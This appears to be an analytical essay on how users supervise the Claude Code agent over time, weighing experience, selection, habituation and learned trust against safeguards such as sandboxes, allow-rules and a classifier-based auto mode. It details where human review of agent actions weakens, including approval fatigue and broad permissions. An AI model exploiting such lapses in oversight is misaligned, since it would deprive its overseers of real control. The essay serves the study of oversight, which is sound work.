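# Separating the effect of user experience from the effect of safeguards on how people supervise AI agents

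## Approvals, experience and safeguards: the background

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running commands, fetching web pages and sending messages. Some of these actions can do harm, so many agents use a permission prompt to ask the user before taking one. Supervision is whatever the user does to oversee the agent, including reading proposed actions, answering permission prompts, stopping the agent midway and choosing how often it has to ask. A safeguard is a product feature meant to prevent or limit harmful actions, such as a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses an agent can reach. People supervise agents differently after months of use than in their first week, and adding a safeguard may also change how they supervise. Measuring a safeguard's effect on supervision therefore requires separating it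 from the effect of experience.

### From 93% to 97%

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, a setting in which a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineering post that explained the design, reported that users accept 93% of manual prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave the figure as "roughly 93%" and attributed it to telemetry, the usage records that a product sends back to its maker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reported 97%. The share of prompts that users refused had therefore fallen from about 7% to 3%, a drop of more than half.

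The two percentages may not count the same thing. Anthropic described them in similar words but gave no period, sample or counting rule for either. A Claude Code user can answer a prompt with "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" or "no", or can dismiss it unanswered. The usage records that Anthropic lets customers export count a dismissal as a rejection, and leaving dismissals out would give a higher approval rate for the same behaviour. Before version 2.1.216, those records also listed some technical failures, such as an input stream closing while a request was pending, as rejections by the user. Later versions list them as automatic decisions, which lowers the number of rejections even if users decide exactly as before. Anthropic has not tied either percentage to these records, so they are only an example of how the counts could differ. Approval was very high in both reports, and it probably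 rose.

Anthropic favors the view that people pay less attention to each approval prompt the more of them they see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which also builds agents, has identified the same weakness. As evidence for its view, Anthropic notes that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval before work starts, but 3% of individual requests. I would not rely too heavily on this contrast, if only because the option that rejects a plan reads "No, keep planning" and invites the user to say what should change, so the 39% includes ordinary editing as well as refusals. Anthropic also grants that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would approve too.

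A change in the mix of users could change the average approval rate even if no individual's behavior changed. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The work people did with it also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, during which the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Management, sales and legal were the fastest-growing occupations outside software. It is not known whether salespeople refuse more prompts than programmers. However, an average cannot fall outside the range of the groups it averages, so a change in the mix alone could raise the rate from 93% to 97% only if some large group already approved at least 97% of prompts.

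Approvals may also rise because the agent has improved. A user who still refuses every bad proposal will refuse less often when there are fewer of them. Anthropic found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This result covers employees in an earlier period, so it cannot explain the later rise in approvals among customers, but it shows that corrections can fall while the agent's work improves.

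The remaining possible explanation is the safeguard, auto mode, which was available between the two reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as initially an opt-in preview on the Team plan. Auto mode might have changed how people answered prompts, or which prompts were left to answer. At the earlier approval rate of 93%, users would approve 930 of 1,000 prompts and reject 70. Removing approved prompts would lower the rate. If all 930 approvals stayed, 41 of the 70 rejections would have to be removed for the rate to reach 97%. A safeguard can therefore produce the rise by removing prompts only if users would have rejected those prompts unusually often.

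Most of the known ways of reducing prompts seem to have the opposite effect, removing routine prompts and leaving those that need more thought. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands inside the sandbox ran without asking, but the agent still had to ask about steps outside it, which are presumably more doubtful. Users also write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. People write these rules for commands they always approve. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for his own coding but returns to manual review when the work touches other teams, so the prompts he still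 answers are the ones he cares about. Anthropic intended auto mode mainly for people who had already turned their prompts off, so it had no prompts to remove for them.

If these were the only factors, approval should have fallen. But it could have risen if the users who rejected most were also the first to hand reviewing to a classifier, because their rejections would no longer be counted. Neither percentage comes with a breakdown that would show whether this happened.

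### How an agent asks, and what each measure records

Until August 2026, Claude Code started in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. In this mode, the model proposes an action, such as a shell command, and the software around the model checks it against the user's rules. A deny-rule blocks the action, and an allow-rule lets it pass. Actions that only read files mostly go ahead without a prompt. For most other actions, the software shows the proposal and waits for the user's answer. Anthropic's documentation describes several other modes, including one that lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking, auto mode, and a bypass mode that skips nearly all prompts and checks.

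Auto-approve means any setting under which the agent acts without asking the user first. It includes auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions, and bypass mode, where almost nothing checks them. An interruption occurs when the user stops the agent while it is working.

The approval rate is the number of approved prompts divided by the number answered. It is cheap to compute, and it contains no information about whether an approval was right. For that, somebody has to plant a prompt with a known correct answer. Anthropic did so with 1,053 paid testers, swapping one prompt per session for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were working in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose, so the figure may not carry over to real projects. Nor does the rate reveal why people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners,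 warns that repeated approval may reflect *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)

 interviewees' habit, fatigue or need to keep moving rather than any growth in trust. And the rate leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and those sessions contribute almost nothing to it.

The share of sessions on auto-approve fills part of that gap, because it records the choice to stop reviewing each action. It does not show what the user does afterwards, so someone who lets the agent run and then reads every changed line counts the same as someone who reads nothing. The measure also depends heavily on defaults. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so a rise in the share from that day may not reflect users' decisions. Records of users switching modes themselves are better evidence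 of a choice.

Time to decide is the interval between the prompt and the user's answer, which Claude Code can log. An answer within half a second leaves little time for reading, but an expert can read a familiar command at a glance. Long intervals are harder to interpret, since the user may be reading or may be away from the computer. Kai keeps three or four sessions open at once, so with manual prompts his waiting times would mostly reflect which window he was looking at.

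Recording whether the user opened an action's details comes closer to observing review itself, if the product offers details to open and logs the click. Many products offer little detail. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of such designs, found that most prompts in production show one raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the whole prompt and still not know what will happen.

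Interruptions are a measure of supervision after approval or without it. Anthropic counts them per turn, which runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Many have little to do with safety. In its sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Longer turns also give users more time to interrupt, so the rate can rise when the work changes.

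Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more and also interrupt more, so the same person can seem neglectful by one measure and vigilant by the other. A study that tracks only approvals will miss this shift from approving individual actions to interrupting.

### Tenure, cohort, calendar effect and exposure time

Suppose a user joins on 1 March, and the maker launches a sandbox for everyone on 1 May. Her tenure is the time since she joined, measured in days unless a study uses another unit (Anthropic's autonomy study uses sessions). On launch day, her tenure is 61 days. Her cohort is the users who joined in the same period, here March. Her cohort never changes, and it may matter separately from tenure because early users of a product often differ from later ones.

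On 15 May the maker upgrades the model. She has 75 days of tenure by then, while someone who joined a week earlier has 7. A change that reaches all users on the same date, whatever their experience, is a calendar effect. The sandbox launch is also a change of this kind, which is one reason it is hard to separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of experience. Her joining date plus her tenure always gives the calendar date.

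Exposure time is how long she has used the product with the safeguard in place. It is zero on 1 May and 30 days on 31 May, when her tenure is 91 days. If she turned the sandbox off for a week, only her tenure would grow during that week. A user who joins on 1 June has 30 days of both tenure and exposure on 1 July, and the two will stay equal as long as he leaves the sandbox on. The March user had no exposure when her tenure was 30 days.

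Users choose when to turn on an opt-in safeguard. Those who turn it on early may already have been supervising differently from other users, so a comparison between adopters and non-adopters includes that earlier difference as well as any effect of the safeguard.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking less care because a safeguard makes the activity seem safer, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes. An agent's user does this only if she knows of the safeguard, believes it lowers the risk and checks less for that reason. Answering fewer prompts because a sandbox generates fewer is not risk compensation. Checking less is sometimes the intended result of a safeguard. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and supplies a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. The concern is that users may relax further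 than the protection warrants, for instance by approving without review a command that reaches outside the sandbox.

An ordinary change in a user's behavior over time can be mistaken for risk compensation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the March user opens the details of 40% of prompts in her first month, 30% in her second and 20% in her third, and would do so with or without a sandbox. The sandbox launches between her second and third months. Someone comparing those two months would see a drop of 10 percentage points and attribute it to the sandbox, which had no effect.

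Drift can also hide a real effect of the sandbox. Suppose that growing experience alone would have raised her interruptions from 6 per 100 turns to 8 in the month after launch, but her confidence in the sandbox lowers them by 2. The analyst sees 6 before and 6 after and reports no reaction. Rapid growth in the user base can have the same result, because newcomers tend to review action by action. Enough of them will keep the overall average steady while each existing user checks less. The approval rate is a particularly poor measure of the effect because, starting from 97%, it can rise by only three points.

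## How supervision changes as users gain experience

The main evidence on how Claude Code users change with experience comes from Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026. It covers interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and measures experience by number of sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran roughly 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

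### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic interprets the two increases as one change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may also have a better sense of when to step in. On this reading, they are still overseeing the agent. Anthropic also concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

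The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, presented the same increase as modest, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair. The interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but a typical Claude Code session has only about four turns, according to Anthropic's later study of expertise. At that length, a new user interrupts about once every five sessions and an experienced user about once every three. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which nobody approves anything has doubled.

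The move to auto-approve also probably doesn't explain all of the extra interruptions. Suppose that auto-approved sessions and other sessions each have a fixed interruption rate, that both kinds have equally many turns, and that experience changes only how often people choose auto-approve. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns while auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. A gap that wide is hard to believe, so new and experienced users probably differ in some other way, such as the length of their turns, the difficulty of their work, or the kind of people they are.

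If turns get longer as users gain experience, interruptions can rise per turn and still fall per action. In its expertise study, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt sets off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If turns lengthened by that much with experience, 100 turns would go from 5 interruptions in 500 actions to 9 in 1,200, a fall from 1% to 0.75% of actions. This is only an illustration, because expertise in that study means how well someone knows the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, however long she has used the agent.

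Task difficulty matters for a similar reason. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks. On its public API, through which other companies build products on Claude, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic offers two explanations for this difference. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. Anthropic cannot check the second explanation on the API because it has no direct measure there of how long someone has been a user. If experienced people do bring harder tasks to Claude Code, part of both curves may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the users' experience.

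Anthropic notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default during the study, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had. Someone who wanted auto-approve on her first day but found the setting in her second month would look the same as someone whose trust had grown.

The gradual rise in average auto-approve use could reflect slow growth in trust or a series of sudden switches by individual users. Anthropic takes it as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust", but auto-approve is a setting that a person turns on or leaves off. If every user switched once, overnight, some in the second week and others in the third month, the average would still climb gradually, and Anthropic also smoothed the plotted line. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the histories of individual users.

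The two curves also leave out much of how people supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites interviews in which developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result afterwards. Neither auto-approval nor interruption captures this final review.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

The study was published on 18 February 2026, 152 days after 19 September 2025. Anyone in the data with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, or about seven per working day. The true average was higher, because the data must have ended before publication. A person who joined on 1 December would have needed more than nine a day to reach 750. Someone who opened Claude Code once a day would have had at most 152 sessions, too few to appear at the experienced end of the curve.

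Five sessions a day is plausible for a professional, particularly one who keeps several open at once, but it is a lot for somebody trying out a new tool. The people with 750 sessions joined early and used the product heavily from the start, whereas the figures for new users cover everyone who joined, including those who gave up after a week.

This difference could produce the auto-approve curve even if no individual user changed how often they auto-approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of new users are heavy users who auto-approve 45% of their sessions from the first day, while the rest auto-approve 12% and quit before their fiftieth session. The average would start at about 20% and rise to 45% once only the heavy users remained.

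Selection is unlikely to explain the whole curve, since people do find settings and get used to tools, but the published figures don't show how much it explains. Anthropic describes the data as all interactive usage by people who signed up after the September date, which is different from following one fixed group from its first session to its 750th. A simple check would be to take the users who reached 750 sessions and measure the share of their first 50 that they auto-approved. A share of about 20% would mean that these users changed, while a share near 40% would mean that most of the rise reflects who stayed.

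Selection aside, the experienced sessions come from late in the study, because nobody could accumulate 750 sessions in the first few weeks, while sessions by new users come from the whole period. Anthropic describes the product's efficiency as improving daily during this time. It also estimates, based on what freelancers would charge, that the value of the average session's task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. So by the time a person reached 750 sessions, they were using a somewhat different product than when they started, probably for different work.

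### How much developers differ from one another

Selection matters only if people differ in how they supervise to begin with, and there is good evidence that they do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked how much autonomy each developer gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They then used a statistical model to separate how much autonomy each developer tends to give across all activities from how much each activity tends to get from all developers.

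Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities accounted for 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). A second model, which did not assume that the scale's steps were equally spaced, gave 29% and 2%. Even for testing, the activity that most often got high autonomy, 12% of developers supervised the agent closely.

Because developers differ, it matters a lot which ones are in the sample at each level of experience. These differences may not be permanent traits. Developers also differ in experience, which could have caused some of the 27.6% of the variation that is between developers. The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, but Wu and colleagues questioned each of them only once, so the survey doesn't record how anyone changed. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error and differences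 in how individual developers treat particular activities.

The small figure for activities also does not rule out that experienced users bring harder tasks, because the survey compared kinds of work without grading their difficulty. "Testing", for example, can mean checking one function or an entire payment system.

Developers with similar amounts of experience evidently still review agents' actions differently. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were, perhaps surprisingly, more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one of seven types of action, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't explained simply by heavy users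 both hearing about more incidents and approving more carelessly. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.76, but its interval, from 1.32 to 5.78, leaves the size of the association quite uncertain.

The survey partly supports Anthropic's idea that users move towards monitoring. A majority, 57%, said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But the most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often when a prompt appeared. This association was significant in 48 of the 77 pairs of activity and action type tested. These developers therefore don't seem to make up for looser delegation by reading prompts more closely.

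These findings all rely on developers' self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites eye-tracking evidence that reviewers checked code labelled as machine-written differently from how they intended to. There is no reason to think people describe their handling of permission prompts more accurately.

Other surveys are consistent with Anthropic's curves but don't show change over time. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which those with more AI experience were willing to accept more autonomy. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting the autonomy of coding agents, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. This suggests that experienced users have little desire to approve every step. The sample included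 almost no beginners, so it can't show whether they want anything different.

### Permissions that stay in force

Some reductions in supervision last because users save them in a settings file. A user who writes an allow-rule in her second week will still not see the matching approval prompts in her twentieth, even if she has forgotten the rule. This makes allow-rules a useful record of how manual approval declines over months. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands.

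Many of these rules are very broad. In the August post that announced the new default, Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for an interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python. An interpreter rule looks narrower, but Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent because a Python script can delete files or send data over the network. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those with allow-rules. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who has written an allow-rule has written one with hardly any limit. If they refer only to users with rules, the combined 48% is about a quarter of all active users. Even then, a great many people have stopped reviewing most of what the agent does in the shell.

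Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who tried bypass mode once the same as someone who uses it every day. Within a fixed group of users, the share can never fall, because it includes everyone who has ever done either. It would keep rising with continued use even if people did not become more trusting.

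The growth in allow-rules was measured by calendar date among whichever users were active at the time, not by how long each person had used the agent. In a growing user base, newcomers without rules hold the share down, so the rise of about five points every five weeks suggests that either existing users were adding rules quickly or newcomers had begun writing them in their first days. The second possibility would have little to do with experience, since a colleague's advice or a setup guide might be enough to prompt a newcomer to write rules.

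Auto mode also makes allow-rules harder to interpret. While it is on, Claude Code suspends any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code until the user switches to another mode. A user who wrote a broad rule in May and moved to auto mode in August would have the same settings file in both months, but in August a classifier would be checking commands that had previously run unchecked. Anyone using allow-rules to measure supervision needs to know which mode each session was in.

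### Fifty prompts in one session

People may also become less careful within a single session, and Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, is evidence that they do. The testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

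This is better evidence of worsening review than a rising approval rate would be. But each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, some who saw it early and others who saw it late. It is sound only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

Whether the test isolates the effect of experience depends on how the vendor decided where to place the dangerous command. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", which doesn't tell us whether the position was random. If it wasn't, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, and they might have approved the command just as readily at their fifth prompt. Their tasks may also have produced more routine commands. Random placement would remove most of this problem, but a tester assigned to see the command at the sixtieth prompt who finished after forty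 would never see it, and the analysis would have to account for such testers.

The late group was also fairly small. If no group's refusal rate exceeded 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 of the 1,053 testers. Its 5% rate would then represent at most about 15 refusals. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 5% figure. The drop from 17% to 5% is unlikely to be chance unless the late group was very small, but the 5% itself is approximate.

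The artificial setting affects the overall level of supervision more clearly than it affects the decline. Testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. They also had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. Neither clearly explains why supervision would fall during the session. Boredom might, since people paid to work on code they don't care about could lose interest faster than developers working on their own projects.

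Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans, and evidence that people review prompts poorly strengthens the case for that decision. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose what to report. The finding may still be true, though an independent study that published its placement rule and the number of testers at each stage would be much stronger evidence.

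### Within a session and over months

Even if the decline is exactly as Anthropic reports, it occurred over 50 prompts within one session. A new user can get through 60 prompts on her first day, while someone who has used the agent for a year starts each session at zero. If attention recovers fully between sessions, both may get worse at supervising during each session without getting worse from month to month. If it recovers only partly, the losses could accumulate. The tester study can't distinguish these cases because it covered only one session per person.

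Discussions of approval fatigue often don't distinguish between fatigue within a session and fatigue across sessions. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that clicking "approve" leads to fatigue "over time", but did not specify whether this meant an afternoon or a year. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. They make no claim about what happens across sessions.

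The decline within a session may also matter less in ordinary use than the 5% figure suggests. In Anthropic's expertise study, a typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average, or about 40 actions per session. Claude Code mostly doesn't ask before actions that only read files, so most sessions probably end well before the fiftieth permission prompt. Longer sessions may still account for a large share of all the permission prompts that people answer.

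The two kinds of change can also be mistaken for each other. If experienced users work in longer sessions, more of their prompts will come late, and they will look less careful on average even if a year of use has not affected them. Allow-rules have the opposite effect because they remove prompts, so an experienced user may answer only a handful in a long day. To separate the two kinds of change, an analyst needs to record, for each prompt, how many came before it in the session and how many sessions the user had already completed. The analyst could then compare the fifth prompt of someone's tenth session with the fifth prompt of her five-hundredth.

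## Habituation, learned trust, fatigue and settings: why the curve has its shape

Whether a user's attention recovers between sessions depends on why it fell. Users may have stopped noticing prompts, gained good reason to trust the agent, become tired or changed a setting. These four groups may look equally lax in an average, but they would react differently to a holiday, a redesigned prompt or a new safeguard.

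| Process | Trigger | Speed | What reverses it | Mark in usage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repeated prompts that look alike | Begins by the second exposure | A break (in part) or a prompt that looks different | Faster answers and fewer opened details on familiar-looking prompts |
| Learned trust | Actions that turn out safe | Fast at first, then slower | A visible failure, or signs that the agent has changed | Less checking of the kinds of action that have gone well |
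| Fatigue | Long stretches of work | Minutes to hours | Rest | Less care late in the day, even over unfamiliar commands |
| Change of settings | A decision, a colleague's tip or a new default | Immediate | Another change of settings | A sudden step in one user's history, often followed by fewer prompts |

### What counts as habituation

Psychologists use "habituation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes Rankin and colleagues' 2009 definition, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes declines in response caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's properties in 1966.

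According to the version of the list in *Learning in Plants*, a paper on the mimosa, the response drops steeply at first and then levels off. It drops faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. If the stimulus stops for long enough, the response recovers, but after several rounds of decline and recovery, each new decline is quicker. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli. A strong, unfamiliar stimulus can bring back the response to the old one. This effect, called dishabituation, also wears off with repetition.

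Dishabituation is easy to confuse with stimulus specificity. Suppose a user has stopped reading Claude Code's ordinary prompts, and then one appears in a completely new format. If she reads it, that shows stimulus specificity, because she never habituated to the new format. Dishabituation occurs if she then also reads the next few ordinary prompts.

Habituation is also different from habit. In the appendices to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe habit as an automatic action triggered by a cue, and habituation as an involuntary loss of attention to the cue itself. Someone who presses Enter before reading a prompt may be showing both. Moving the "yes" button would disrupt her habit but might not make her read the prompt.

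### Security warnings over five days and three weeks

The best evidence on recovery comes from the same paper. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each. Twenty looked the same every time, and the other 20 changed with each showing, for example by gaining a red background or a jiggling animation. Each image stayed on screen for three seconds, and participants rated its severity.

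Participants' eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition lowered the average by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. Overnight, the average rose by about 0.37, so about half of each day's loss carried over to the next. If permission prompts work the same way, part of the decline that Anthropic's paid testers showed within one session would accumulate over a working week.

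The experiment showed 160 warnings in about 15 minutes, which is very different from ordinary computer use. Fewer fixations also do not necessarily mean worse decisions, because a person may need fewer glances to understand a familiar picture.

Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because the researchers also showed 20 new software screenshots each day as a baseline, and a tired participant should respond less to new images as well as old ones. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used a similar control with 22 people and found that the response in visual areas of the brain kept falling over six showings. Some other regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their response to both declined at a similar rate, so looking important evidently does not protect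 warnings from habituation.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a large drop in visual processing at only the second exposure to a warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, in the scanner and in a separate mouse-tracking test. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reported the same advantage among 80 people using their own computers. These studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) explains that the five-day experiment used the four variations that had held attention best out of twelve, so an ordinary redesign might hold attention less well.

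Because none of this shows that people make worse decisions, Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks, using what appeared to be an independent app store on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. They analyzed the 102 students who completed at least seven days. These students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

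The researchers randomly assigned some students to a warning that always looked the same and others to one that kept changing its appearance. At first, both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw the unchanging warning refused 55%, and those who saw the changing one refused 76%.

A new color or animation carries no information about whether an app is safe, so learned trust should have affected both groups about equally. Boredom with the daily task should have too. About two-thirds of the 32-point fall in the first group, 21 points, therefore seems to depend on the warning always looking the same. If some of the changing designs had made the apps seem more dangerous by looking more alarming, the second group should have started out more cautious, but it didn't.

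The remaining 11 points are harder to explain. Students may have habituated to the parts of the warning that stayed constant, or grown tired of the study. They may also have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, since no installation harmed them. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and call it the "crying wolf" effect.

Attention recovered in the field too. In the statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 3%, and a break of a day or more roughly doubled those odds. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the decline, because the recovery is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

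The speed of these declines limits how much of Anthropic's tenure curve habituation can explain. Three weeks of using the app store produced about 70 warnings, and a Claude Code user in manual mode can see that many prompts in a day or two. Much of habituation's effect should therefore appear in the first few days, yet auto-approve use was still higher at 750 sessions than at 50. The students' refusals had not clearly levelled off by the end, so a slower decline could have continued, but something else probably causes most of the later rise.

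### Clinical alerts: repetition or overload

Clinicians also dismiss most of the alerts they see. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses clinical records to examine whether clinicians ignore alerts because they have too much to process or because the same alert loses its effect over time. The data cover 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years.

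Having more patients or more appointments made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per appointment. It also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

A repeated reminder is likely to be less useful, so dismissing it is not necessarily a sign of habituation. If a patient refused a vaccine in March, the doctor has good reason to dismiss the reminder in June. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Some of them may have been sticking to a decision that was still right. A developer who approves the same test command for the fortieth time may also be repeating a sound decision.

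Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization more directly by tracking acceptance of six newly introduced reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of desensitization.

That is a fair summary of their data, but the test could have missed habituation. A monthly average would hide a drop that mostly happened in the first few exposures. These clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been habituated to the format before the new reminders arrived. *The Fog of Warnings*, a paper reporting two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications can spread to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell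 them apart. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized trial by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The studies suggest that repetition alone can reduce attention, but that people also respond less to prompts that rarely contain useful information. Both effects will appear in usage records as a rise in approvals.

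### Learned trust as a rational response

A user who checks less because the agent has been reliable may be making a good decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new user expects 1 in 20 of the agent's actions to be harmful, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already seen 20 actions, one of them harmful. In Bayesian terms, she has a Beta(1, 19) prior. If the next *n* actions are all safe, her estimate of the chance that the following one is harmful becomes

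1 / (20 + *n*).

Checking an action is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

(chance of harm) × (chance that she catches it) × (loss from the harm) > (cost of checking).

If a check takes 20 seconds, she catches 80% of harmful actions, and a harmful action takes two hours to repair, then a check on her first day saves her an expected 288 seconds. After 100 safe actions the expected saving is 48 seconds, and after 268 it is 20 seconds, the same as the time the check takes. From then on, checking every action takes more time than it can be expected to save.

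Her behavior changes all at once when her gradually changing beliefs reach the threshold. Other people will reach theirs at different times, because mistakes in their work do more harm or they started with less confidence in the agent, so the average can climb for months. Unlike habituation, learned trust can therefore readily explain a curve that is still rising after hundreds of sessions.

Habituation can also reduce the number of safe actions after which it is reasonable to stop checking, because someone who reads prompts badly gains little from reading them. If the user caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused, checking would stop being worthwhile after 29 safe actions. She may not realize that habituation is why her checks find so little.

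### When harms are rare

The argument for checking less is strongest when mistakes are fairly common and easy to see and fix. A few hundred safe actions are then good evidence that the agent is reliable, and an occasional mistake does little harm. The argument is much weaker when the main danger is a rare disaster.

Suppose a harmful action in the example would lose the user 200 hours instead of two, perhaps by deleting a customer database. With the other numbers unchanged, she should keep checking until she has seen 28,780 safe actions. But if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 76% chance that the first 268 will all be safe, and she may well conclude that the agent can be trusted. If she stops checking then, each check she skips saves her 20 seconds but loses her an expected 576 seconds.

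She has correctly learned that harm is uncommon, but she is wrong to think this shows it is uncommon enough. If 1.1% of actions caused harm, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 268 safe actions in a row. No one could realistically gain enough personal experience to tell a rate of 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 500,000.

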